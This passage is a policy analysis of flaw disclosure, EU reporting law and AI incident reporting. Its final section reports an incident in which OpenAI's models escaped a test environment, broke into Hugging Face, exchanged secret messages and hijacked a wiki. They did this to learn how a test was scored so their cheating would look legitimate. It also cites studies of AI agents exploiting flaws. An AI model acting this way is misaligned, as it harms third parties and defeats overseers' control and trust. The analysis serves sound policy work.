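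Some victims came to light two days later. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that intruders had attacked targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, and that the campaign led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. The absence of mass attacks therefore did not mean that there were no serious ones. A thief of model weights would also be more interested in a few well-chosen targets than in millions of websites, so counts of mass attacks are a poor measure of that threat.

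Whittaker concludes that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. That seems fair for the ten weeks from 11 August, when a growing number of people kept the working attack off the internet. But he also notes that the bugs were hard to exploit, which would have slowed attackers even without an embargo. PHP2Shell is a single case, so nobody can say how much the embargo and the difficulty of exploiting the bugs each contributed.

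*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them because an earlier PHP2Shell fix had been incomplete. The first SharePoint fix was also incomplete. In both cases, a release trigger tied to the first fix would have taken effect while part of the weakness was still open. Waiting a few weeks after the fix would give outside researchers time to test it before State A released more about the method.

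### How much a description helps an attacker

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) compared attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws were disclosed. They searched records from 11 million computers for files that exploited known flaws, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average and usually hit few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

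The study measures the effect of public disclosure, while a confidential notice to a few governments reaches far fewer people. Attackers also already knew about all 18 flaws. Still, the range is a good reason to keep a flaw's description off the open internet until a fix exists. It also fits the PHP case, where attempts rose to the millions only after the official release.

Attackers now start exploiting flaws sooner. *State of Exploitation 2026*, by the security firm VulnCheck, found that about 29% of the flaws it added in 2025 to its count of those known to have been exploited had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published, up from about 24% in 2024. In July 2026, the security firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed a serious flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, and attack tools were public within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026).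 Searchlight's researchers had held back the details, which gave defenders less than a day, and published their full account only after the tools had begun to circulate.

AI probably explains some of this speed. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested an AI agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when given the published description of each flaw, but only 7% (one flaw) without it.

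Later work has tested far more flaws, mostly with the description supplied:

- Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a system of AI agents that starts from a flaw's public database entry. It produced working exploits for 428 of 841 recent flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each.
- Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, gave agents a written description and the program's source code for 1,507 flaws, and asked them to trigger each one. The best combination of agent and model succeeded on 11.9%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 83.1% on the same test for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

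The two tests differ from each other and from Fang's, so the percentages do not form a single trend. Triggering a flaw, as *CyberGym* requires, is also easier than using it to break into a system. But scores on *CyberGym* itself rose very sharply in about a year, and a written description of a flaw is now much more useful to an attacker with little skill.

The other half of Fang's comparison has changed too. Lorenc says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same issue using its own tools, a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched. This is a company's account of its own work, and PHP's public source code makes the search easier. But Calif and OpenAI had also found the same root cause independently, so the account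 is quite believable.

If a product's name and a rumour are enough for a capable team to find the flaw overnight, State A's plan to give the laboratories the product's name is riskier than it would have been in 2024. State A still has to share the name, but it should send it to all the laboratories within the same hour and ask them to disconnect the product that day. If it told the most trusted laboratories first and the others a week later, anyone who learned the name from a leak could have up to a week to attack the laboratories that hadn't been warned.

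### The chance that someone leaks

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance that none leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | 5 recipients | 20 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
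| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, a notice to 20 laboratories has an 18% chance of leaking, and an embargo the size of PHP's has a 63% chance. Nobody has measured the true figure, but MAPP's history allows a rough check. Microsoft published about 200 monthly rounds of fixes between the programme's start and July 2025. If MAPP had only 50 members and each had a 1% chance of leaking per round, about 40% of the rounds, or some 80, would have leaked. Outsiders know of one proven leak and a few suspected ones. Either 1% is much too high for an ordinary warning, or most leaks stay hidden. The first possibility would not reassure State A much, because a flaw that opens the way to frontier model weights is worth far more than an ordinary one.

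Leaks by different recipients are also unlikely to be independent. If ten recipients are in one country, a single order from its government could expose all ten notices. Members of the PHP embargo shared a Slack channel, so one stolen password might have exposed whatever they had posted there. One breach can also lead to another, as when Lorenc cited how much was already public as a reason for releasing early.

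This dependence does not necessarily make a leak more likely. With 20 recipients at 1% each, the chance of at least one leak cannot exceed 20%, however the recipients influence one another. It could be as low as 1% if they all leaked together or not at all. So 18% is close to the worst case for 20 recipients, if the 1% is right. Dependence does affect the damage, because one cause can make many recipients leak at once. Spreading the recipients across separate channels would limit this, but State A would have more channels to protect.

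### What silence costs

The leak calculation counts only one side, because the thief can rob other laboratories without any leak if State A says nothing.

Suppose 20 laboratories run the software and, without a warning, the thief would steal a model from one in ten of them before the maker has a fix, which means two more thefts. Suppose also that a warning that names the product would prevent both thefts but has an 18% chance of leaking. Silence would then be the better choice only if a leak led to more than about 11 thefts on average (2 divided by 0.18). That is hard to imagine when the laboratories have already disconnected the product. If the warning prevented only one of the two thefts, the threshold would fall to between five and six, which is still high.

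A laboratory that has disconnected the product gains much less from the exact description of the flaw than from the product's name. If sending the description to the laboratories prevented one additional theft in every ten such incidents, an 18% chance of a leak would outweigh that benefit once a leak caused more than about half a theft on average. The numbers are invented, but the two thresholds are far enough apart to support treating the name and the exact flaw differently, as State A's labelled notice does.

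The calculation leaves out everyone else who uses the software. A leak of the product's name could endanger hospitals and shops that nobody has warned, which have no model weights but could suffer other losses. This group was large in the PHP case. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, although not all of them were necessarily vulnerable. If State A's software is a specialised tool for training models, few people outside the laboratories would be at risk. If it is as common as PHP, the maker has a strong case for keeping even the name secret until the fix is nearly ready.

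Keeping a flaw secret also becomes less safe with time, because other people may find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of secretly held flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put yearly rediscovery at 15% to 20% for the software it studied. Both used data from before AI systems could search code well. In the PHP case, two organisations reported the same root cause on the same day, after it had gone unrepaired for two years. State A should assume that a flaw it keeps to itself may stay secret for weeks rather than years.

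Some users will never get a fix. PHP's October repairs covered only version 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a fix. State A would never release the information if it waited until every user was safe. It could instead ask the affected laboratories to confirm that they have installed the fix or removed the product, and set a final date for those that do not answer.

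## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: delaying a warning to other member states

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software on the EU market, including products from manufacturers based outside the EU. It requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The national authority that receives a report must share it with other member states, but may delay doing so in cases the law specifies.

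### How a report reaches other member states

Under Article 14, the first two deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The table is based on the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Deadline | Report | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning | The existence of an exploited flaw, and the member states where the manufacturer knows the product is available |
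| 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Notification | General information about the product, the flaw and the way attackers exploit it; protective steps for the manufacturer and users; how sensitive the manufacturer considers the information |
| 14 days after a remedy is available | Final report | A description of the flaw, its severity and its impact; any information about the attacker; details of the remedy |

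A manufacturer does not have to describe the flaw fully until a remedy exists, although the authority may ask for an update earlier. China's regulation is much riskier in this respect because it requires a flaw's technical characteristics to be reported within two days. The Act sets the same first two deadlines for severe incidents, such as an attacker planting malicious code in a manufacturer's update system. The final report on an incident is due a month after the second report.

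Manufacturers file their reports on the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, built and runs. Each report goes to the national response team of the member state where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. If the manufacturer has no EU base, a list of alternatives determines the member state, starting with the country of its authorised representative. ENISA normally receives the report at the same time as that team.

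The first team must then forward the report without delay to the teams in every other member state where the manufacturer has said the product is available. Each team also gives its national product regulator the information the regulator needs. A report about a popular program can therefore reach response teams in all 27 member states.

### When the first team may wait

Article 16(2) lets the first team delay forwarding a report in "exceptional circumstances", on cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. The manufacturer can ask for a delay, and the team should consider how sensitive the manufacturer rated the information, but the team decides and can act without a request. The Act gives no say to the breached organisation or to the governments waiting for the warning.

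*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out the permitted grounds for delay. Four of them concern the content of the report. Before using any of these four, the team must conclude that the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and that restrictions such as TLP or PAP labels would not reduce the risks enough. The team should therefore normally send a labelled report rather than delay it. The nuclear convention's withholding clause does not require this weighing.

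| Ground for delay | Who has to wait | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects to provide a remedy within 72 hours | Other teams | After 72 hours, if no remedy has appeared |
| The report contains enough to build an attack | Other teams | When an effective remedy is available |
| Part of the report is enough for other teams to reduce the risk | Other teams, for the rest of the report | When an effective remedy is available |
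| The first team is a go-between in a coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher and a manufacturer agree when to reveal a flaw | Other teams | When the delay is no longer strictly necessary and the parties consent |
| A cyber incident casts doubt on a team's ability to keep secrets | That team | When it tells the other teams that it has recovered |
| A team's capabilities are inadequate to keep the report confidential | That team | When it proves that it has fixed the problem |
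| An incident has compromised the platform | Anyone who would receive the report through it | When ENISA confirms that the platform is secure again |

Only the first ground has a limit in hours. The second could keep a report from other countries for months if the manufacturer is slow to publish a fix. PHP's maintainers, for example, took ten weeks from the first working attack to publish one. The Commission expects teams to need the second ground only rarely, for instance when a flawed version of a program differs so little from a safe one that even an unskilled attacker could find the flaw.

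A team that delays must immediately tell ENISA why, and when it intends to forward the report. ENISA usually has the full report already. But the manufacturer can restrict what ENISA sees of the 72-hour notification by marking one of three conditions:

- As far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the first team's member state.
- Sharing the report would probably reveal information contrary to that state's essential interests.
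- Sharing it would itself create an imminent and high cybersecurity risk.

ENISA then learns only that a report exists, that the manufacturer has raised security grounds, what kind of product the report concerns, and the general nature of the exploit. If ENISA sees a systemic risk to the EU's internal market, it must recommend that the first team release the full report, but it cannot order the release.

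Under the nuclear convention, a recipient may never learn that the sender left something out. The Act partly solves this problem, because ENISA knows that a report is being held back and can ask about it. The other member states may not know, since Article 16 does not require the first team to tell them about a delay. The Act also requires a company to mark a threat to a state's essential interests, which is odd because a manufacturer will rarely know what those interests are unless its government tells it.

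### The experts' objection

While the EU was negotiating the law, 56 security experts urged it to reconsider the reporting duty. In their letter of 3 October, included in R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of government agencies would hold a "real-time database" of unfixed flaws. This would tempt criminals and spies to break in, they wrote, and governments could use the flaws for surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group that joined the letter, feared that governments would add reported flaws to their "offensive arsenals". The experts also expected manufacturers to become less receptive to outside researchers if each disclosure led to a wave of reports to governments.

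The experts proposed deleting the reporting duty or changing it in four ways. The final text clearly adopts only one of these changes, an exemption for flaws that researchers exploit in good faith. It keeps the 24-hour deadline, although the experts wanted manufacturers to report only after a remedy was public. The experts also wanted to use ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on disclosing flaws, as a baseline, and to ban the use of reports for intelligence or attacks. Articles 14 to 17 do not mention the standard or include such a ban.

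The Act protects better against leaks than against espionage. The early reports contain little detail, the first team can delay sharing them, and ENISA must set rules that restrict information about unfixed flaws to people who need to know it. If each of the 27 teams had a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%. A delay that left the details with only the first team and ENISA would reduce that chance to about 2%.

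Keeping the early reports short was a better safeguard in 2023 than it is now. The letter argued that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it existed. Chainguard's account of finding the PHP flaw overnight with AI's help supports this. But the Act covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already using. Withholding the warning would not stop that attacker, and other countries may need it to protect themselves.

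The experts' objection about espionage still stands. A need-to-know rule limits the number of readers, but a government could claim that its intelligence service needs to know. Recital 14 of the Act (Springlex, 2024) leaves member states responsible for national security. An explicit ban would be hard to enforce, but it would at least give officials a legal reason to refuse an intelligence agency's request for a report.

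Six governments recently raised the danger of concentrating reports in one place, though they were discussing a different system. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify several EU digital laws, includes a single entry point for reports of cyber incidents. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) warns that bringing together the reports of 27 states would pose a very significant risk to national security. About three weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a presentation to member states, had listed a design with no central storage as one option. This evidently did not satisfy the six governments, which proposed a website that would direct companies to the right national authority without collecting any reports. They share the experts' fear of a central target but not their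 distrust of governments, since they want national authorities to remain the direct recipients of every report.

### Experience since September 2026

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duties took effect on schedule, on 11 September 2026. The platform opened the same day, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). In its first version, manufacturers have to type their reports into a web form in English, and the platform does not yet take voluntary reports. A laboratory that discovered thieves had got in through a flaw in someone else's software could therefore not yet use the platform to report it.

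ENISA does not appear to have published any figures on reports or delays. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028, and the Act does not require that report to say how often teams held information back. The most useful figures would be the number and length of the delays, the grounds for them, and how often a team rejected ENISA's recommendation to share. The PHP flaws of October 2026 may not have provided an early test, because what the Act calls open-source software stewards, which may include the PHP Foundation, have no duty to report until December 2027.

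The delegated regulation on delay is the main addition to the reporting rules since the EU adopted the Act. The Commission adopted it on 11 December 2025, the deadline in Article 14, and published it in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus is unlikely to change the rules on delay. Its full title, on the cover note to the European Central Bank's *ECB Opinion* (2026), lists the laws it would amend, and the Cyber Resilience Act is not among them. The proposal is also far from becoming law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament has since paused its own talks because its largest political group is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation.

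### State A as a member state

Suppose State A belongs to the EU and the manufacturer of the flawed software has its main base there. Once State A tells the manufacturer about the flaw, the manufacturer may have only 24 hours to report it. The Act's recitals describe a flaw as exploited when the manufacturer "establishes" that an attacker used it to cause a breach. A manufacturer that has only a government's word might argue that it has not yet established this, and the Act does not specify how much evidence is enough.

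The early warning would reveal little. In the 72-hour notification, the maker could cite State A's essential interests as a reason to restrict what ENISA sees. State A's response team could then use the third ground in the table to withhold details of the flaw while sending other teams the product's name and advice to disconnect it. This resembles the labelled notice State A would send under TLP. The maker must also inform affected users directly, and the rules on delay do not suspend that duty. The laboratories could therefore get a warning without waiting for their governments to pass it on.

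One weakness of the plan is that advice may count as a "remedy". The delegated regulation ends the delay once an effective measure "such as a security update or user guidance" is available. Advice to disconnect the software is user guidance, and it would protect a laboratory that followed it. Read literally, the regulation could oblige State A's team to send the full notification once it gave this advice, even though the flaw was still unfixed. The word "effective" leaves some room to argue otherwise, and would also help justify further delay if the first fix proved incomplete, as it did for SharePoint. An AI agreement should avoid this dispute by making the release of method details depend on a tested fix rather than advice.

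If the maker were based in State B, State B's team would receive the report and decide whether to delay it. Only State B's essential interests would count, even though the secret source belongs to State A. The grounds for delay in the delegated regulation also don't cover intelligence sources. State A would have to protect its source by telling the maker about the flaw without explaining how it knew.

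It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the theft of the weights under this Act. The definition of a severe incident centres on the security of products and their users, and a stolen model might endanger other people without making the developer's products less secure. The EU AI Act has separate rules on serious incidents involving AI models.

### What rival states would lack

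The Act's rule on delay works largely because the member states already share a legal system. The Act applies in all of them without national legislation, whereas the nuclear convention protects confidential information only as far as each recipient's law allows. If a team held reports back without good reason, the Commission could take its government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can ultimately impose fines. Manufacturers also have a strong reason to report because they want to keep selling in the EU.

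Rival states could copy the list of grounds and the duty to explain a delay, but they would need someone to receive the explanation. ENISA can fill this role because every member state accepts it as an EU agency. An international AI body could do the same only if rivals trusted it to know which notices they were holding back. Without such a body, the states waiting for a warning would again be unable to tell a justified delay from a cover-up.

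The grounds for excluding a particular team would be the hardest to transfer to an AI agreement. A team that has been hacked is supposed to tell the others when it has recovered, but a government would be reluctant to admit to a rival that its response team had been hacked. The grounds also concern whether a team can keep a secret, while State A worries that a receiving state might keep the secret and use it. If the drafters added suspected misuse as a ground, State A could exclude a government it distrusted. But rivals distrust each other most of the time, so they could use the same ground to withhold almost every warning.

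## AI incident reporting laws and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Governments learn about flaws in products through laws like the Cyber Resilience Act. Other laws mostly determine whether they learn that someone has stolen an AI model. These laws set out when developers must report an incident and how officials must protect the report. They also limit what a state can put in a notice to other states, because it cannot pass on what companies haven't reported and may have to keep some of what they have reported secret.

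Four sets of rules matter most here. The EU AI Act has a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a rule on cyber incidents at publicly traded companies.

| Rules | Must a company report a weight theft? | Contents of the report | Can the public obtain it? | Can it go to a foreign government? |
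|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories of the Code must, within five days; others only if the theft leads to a harm listed in the Act | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and, later, root causes | Only if no exception in EU access law applies | Yes, to regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |
| SB 53 | Only if it leads to death or injury, within 15 days | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | No | The law names only US recipients |
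| RAISE Act | Much as in California, but within 72 hours | Much as in California | Officials can withhold trade secrets and details that endanger computer security | The law sets up no channel |
| SEC rule | Only if it is important to investors, within four business days of the company deciding that it is | Nature, scope, timing and impact on the company | Yes, immediately | Yes, since anyone can read it |

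### Weight theft under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the largest and most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

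The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A thief who copies the weights and keeps them on a private server causes none of these at first, unless the loss of a secret counts as harm to property. The Code of Practice fills most of this gap because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the theft of weights. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A developer that has not signed could argue that a theft that has harmed nobody is not yet a serious incident.

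Under the Code, the first report covers the basic facts and the developer's response. The analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, can follow later. For a weight theft, that analysis would contain most of the details about the method, so the AI Office can learn of the theft before it holds a description of the flaw. Sending the first report should also create little legal risk for the developer, since the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

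### Who may see a report to the AI Office

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with national security and the conduct of investigations. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The nuclear convention has no such deletion rule, although deleting data helps protect it from later leaks.

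The Act does not exempt incident reports from the EU's general law on access to documents, so a journalist can ask for one. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It can also refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The handling clause must therefore be in place before any sharing starts, which is safer than relying on a label in the message. But the provision covers only "regulatory authorities", and another country's AI security body may be a response team or an intelligence agency. Article 78 also allows for cross-border warnings, which State A could probably use to advise foreign laboratories to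 disconnect a product, but this would be a weak basis for forwarding a developer's full report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft could therefore lawfully not report it during the weeks when a warning would most help other laboratories.

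Gomez and colleagues compared the Californian and EU incident rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Both gaps matter for the theft of model weights, which may hurt nobody for months but which the developer can't undo.

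California gives strong protection to the reports it does receive, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Foreign governments are not on the list, so they would normally have to hear of an incident from the federal government. Even then, they might learn little, because the law requires only a short, plain description. A leaked report would therefore do limited damage, but a government that relied on it could not share details of the methods involved.

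From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised incident totals each year, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's security. Because California has so few frontier developers, even totals could identify a victim.

The New York legislature first passed a broader bill, which covered a theft of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with a definition that largely follows California's. The first version was better for weight theft because it did not require anyone to be harmed before a theft had to be reported. New York's general freedom-of-information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger computer systems, so incident reports would have some protection even without a special exemption.

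Countries without a frontier developer can demand even less. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Many of the reporting duties came from older regimes and applied to organisations that use AI, not those that build the models. These countries will often depend on another government's notice and may have no information of their own to share in return.

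### The SEC rule

The SEC's 2023 rule serves investors. A listed company must publish the main facts of a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company may leave out technical information about its response, systems and weaknesses if the detail would impede its response or repairs. This exception protects the company that suffered the breach but does not mention other companies with the same weakness, which may still be exposed after the first company finishes its repairs. In practice, the rule requires so little technical detail that a company would seldom have to describe a flaw.

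The US Attorney General can delay publication by finding in writing that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 days. Any further delay requires an exemption from the SEC. AT&T used this procedure in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice found that a delay was justified, and AT&T disclosed the breach in July, about three months after learning of it.

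If State A were the United States and the developer were a listed company, officials would need to consider this rule before telling the developer what their source had reported. The company would then have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft was material, and the four days would begin once it decided that it was. The thief would learn from a public filing that someone had discovered the theft, even if the filing contained nothing about the method. State A should therefore prepare the Attorney General's finding before it briefs the company.

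### How the Hugging Face incident became public

The best-documented recent example of how details of an AI breach come out is an intrusion by AI models rather than a theft of model weights. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main intrusion took place on 11–13 July, and the material taken included four private code repositories.

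The table draws on that report, OpenAI's earlier statements, an account by the software developer Simon Willison, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date | Publication | New information | Left out or still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first announcement | An AI agent had broken into some of its systems | Which model the agent used; Hugging Face did not know |
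| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's models were responsible; the breach involved an unknown flaw in another company's software | The product's name and most technical details |
| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The product's name; the models had also used accounts at four other services | The names of those services |
| 29 July | Hugging Face's post-mortem | Lines of code and evidence from its own systems | The results of OpenAI's investigation |
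| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | The agents' secret communication, with examples of their messages | A full written account |
| 26 August | OpenAI's 37-page technical report | The sequence of events, their causes and OpenAI's repairs | The exact prompt, and the name of one outside organisation |
| 26 August | A 91-page report by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research | How the agents reasoned and worked together | Most of the raw reasoning, and some figures |

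The companies made the connection by comparing technical traces. On 20 July, OpenAI found keys to Hugging Face accounts among files it had preserved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the keys and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, but neither had yet established what had happened. This is a good argument for exchanging traces privately and early, even if the sender cannot yet explain them.

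### What the first statement got wrong

OpenAI (2026) described its findings of 21 July as preliminary, and parts of the account later changed. The July statement credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The August report shows that the alert came on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended, and that an internal team had seen related behaviour in late May. The July statement was accurate but incomplete, and it made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was.

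The statement also attributed the attack to a search for test answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. A defender who relied on the first account would have protected the wrong files. State A should therefore mark which parts of an early notice are inference, especially claims about what the thief wanted.

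### Details that OpenAI held back

OpenAI told the maker of the flawed software about the problem before publicly naming the product. On 21 July, it was still working with the maker on a fix. In an update a week later, it named the product but did not say whether a fix was ready. By the time of the full report, OpenAI had helped the maker reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. This order was sensible, but OpenAI did not announce in advance its conditions for releasing details, so outsiders could not tell why it released each one when it did.

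Public reporting on the incident also concealed the identities of some third parties. The technical report calls one affected service "Organization 1", without giving a reason for the pseudonym. METR left out search terms that would have identified services not yet publicly linked to the incident. A pseudonym is useful when the service's name would not help anyone defend themselves, but a knowledgeable reader may still guess the name from a long description of what happened there.

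Forlini criticised OpenAI for omitting the exact prompt that its researchers gave the agents. She suggested that OpenAI might not regard changes to the prompt as an important security measure, but the company did not respond to her question. She also found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the agents' real messages. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, does include some of those messages.

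The report leaves out code but could still help an attacker, because it explains the intrusion step by step in prose, which may be all an AI agent needs to repeat it. A state that checks a notice only for code and network addresses would miss this risk. The work on fixes before publication gave stronger protection than leaving out code.

### The terms of the METR investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' work, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. In return, OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

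METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations for intellectual property reasons, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The public version begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

States could use this method in a notice. Someone who had seen the original material marked many of the gaps and vouched that the unmarked ones did not change the findings, whereas the nuclear convention lets a sender leave gaps unmarked. However, marking a gap also reveals information. The sentence "We have removed how the victim detected the theft" would be safe in many notices, but in State A's case it could encourage the thief to look for an informant.

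The reason for the limit on quotations was commercial, which would not count as a security reason under the IAEA's draft guide. A government that received such a report in confidence would need to know whether each redaction protected security or trade secrets. Otherwise, it might keep harmless information from other states for fear of helping an attacker.

### Criticism of the disclosures

Most published criticism was about a lack of detail. Two days after OpenAI's first statement, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for "more transparency". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and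 wanted the law to require this if companies refused.

Hugging Face, the victim, was much happier. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praising OpenAI's collaboration and saying that no company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. But he spoke on 21 July, before anyone had seen how much the full reports would contain, and his company had direct access to OpenAI's investigators.

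The argument for restraint came mostly from those making the disclosures. METR acknowledged that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected its judgement calls when drafting and redacting, but it stood by its conclusions. The health regulations depend on a similar bargain with governments.

The commenter has the better argument about scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. Other laboratories and governments would particularly want an independent view of these subjects. The agreement was still worth making, because METR published far more about the agents' behaviour than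 outsiders would otherwise have learned.

### What the EU's AI Office learned

OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, according to Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). The Act does not require the Office to publish such disclosures. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose model had been involved in separate hacks, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office could not compel either company to say more until 2 August, when its powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines took effect, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

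The AI Office later used the first of these powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had sent both companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. METR's investigation did not cover security safeguards, among other subjects, which may explain why long public reports did not satisfy the regulator.

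A second OpenAI incident shows what the Commission will reveal about a confidential report. In September, it confirmed that OpenAI had reported how its agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. These details rarely help a copycat, but they can expose the developer's defences, so the Office would need to guard that part of a report on stolen weights especially well.

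The Commission also told Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident. Such answers help the public check whether companies obey the law, but they would be risky after a secret weight theft, when even the existence of a report is sensitive. If the Commission usually confirms or denies reports, a refusal to comment would attract attention. It should therefore always refuse to say whether it has received a report of weight theft, even when it has not.

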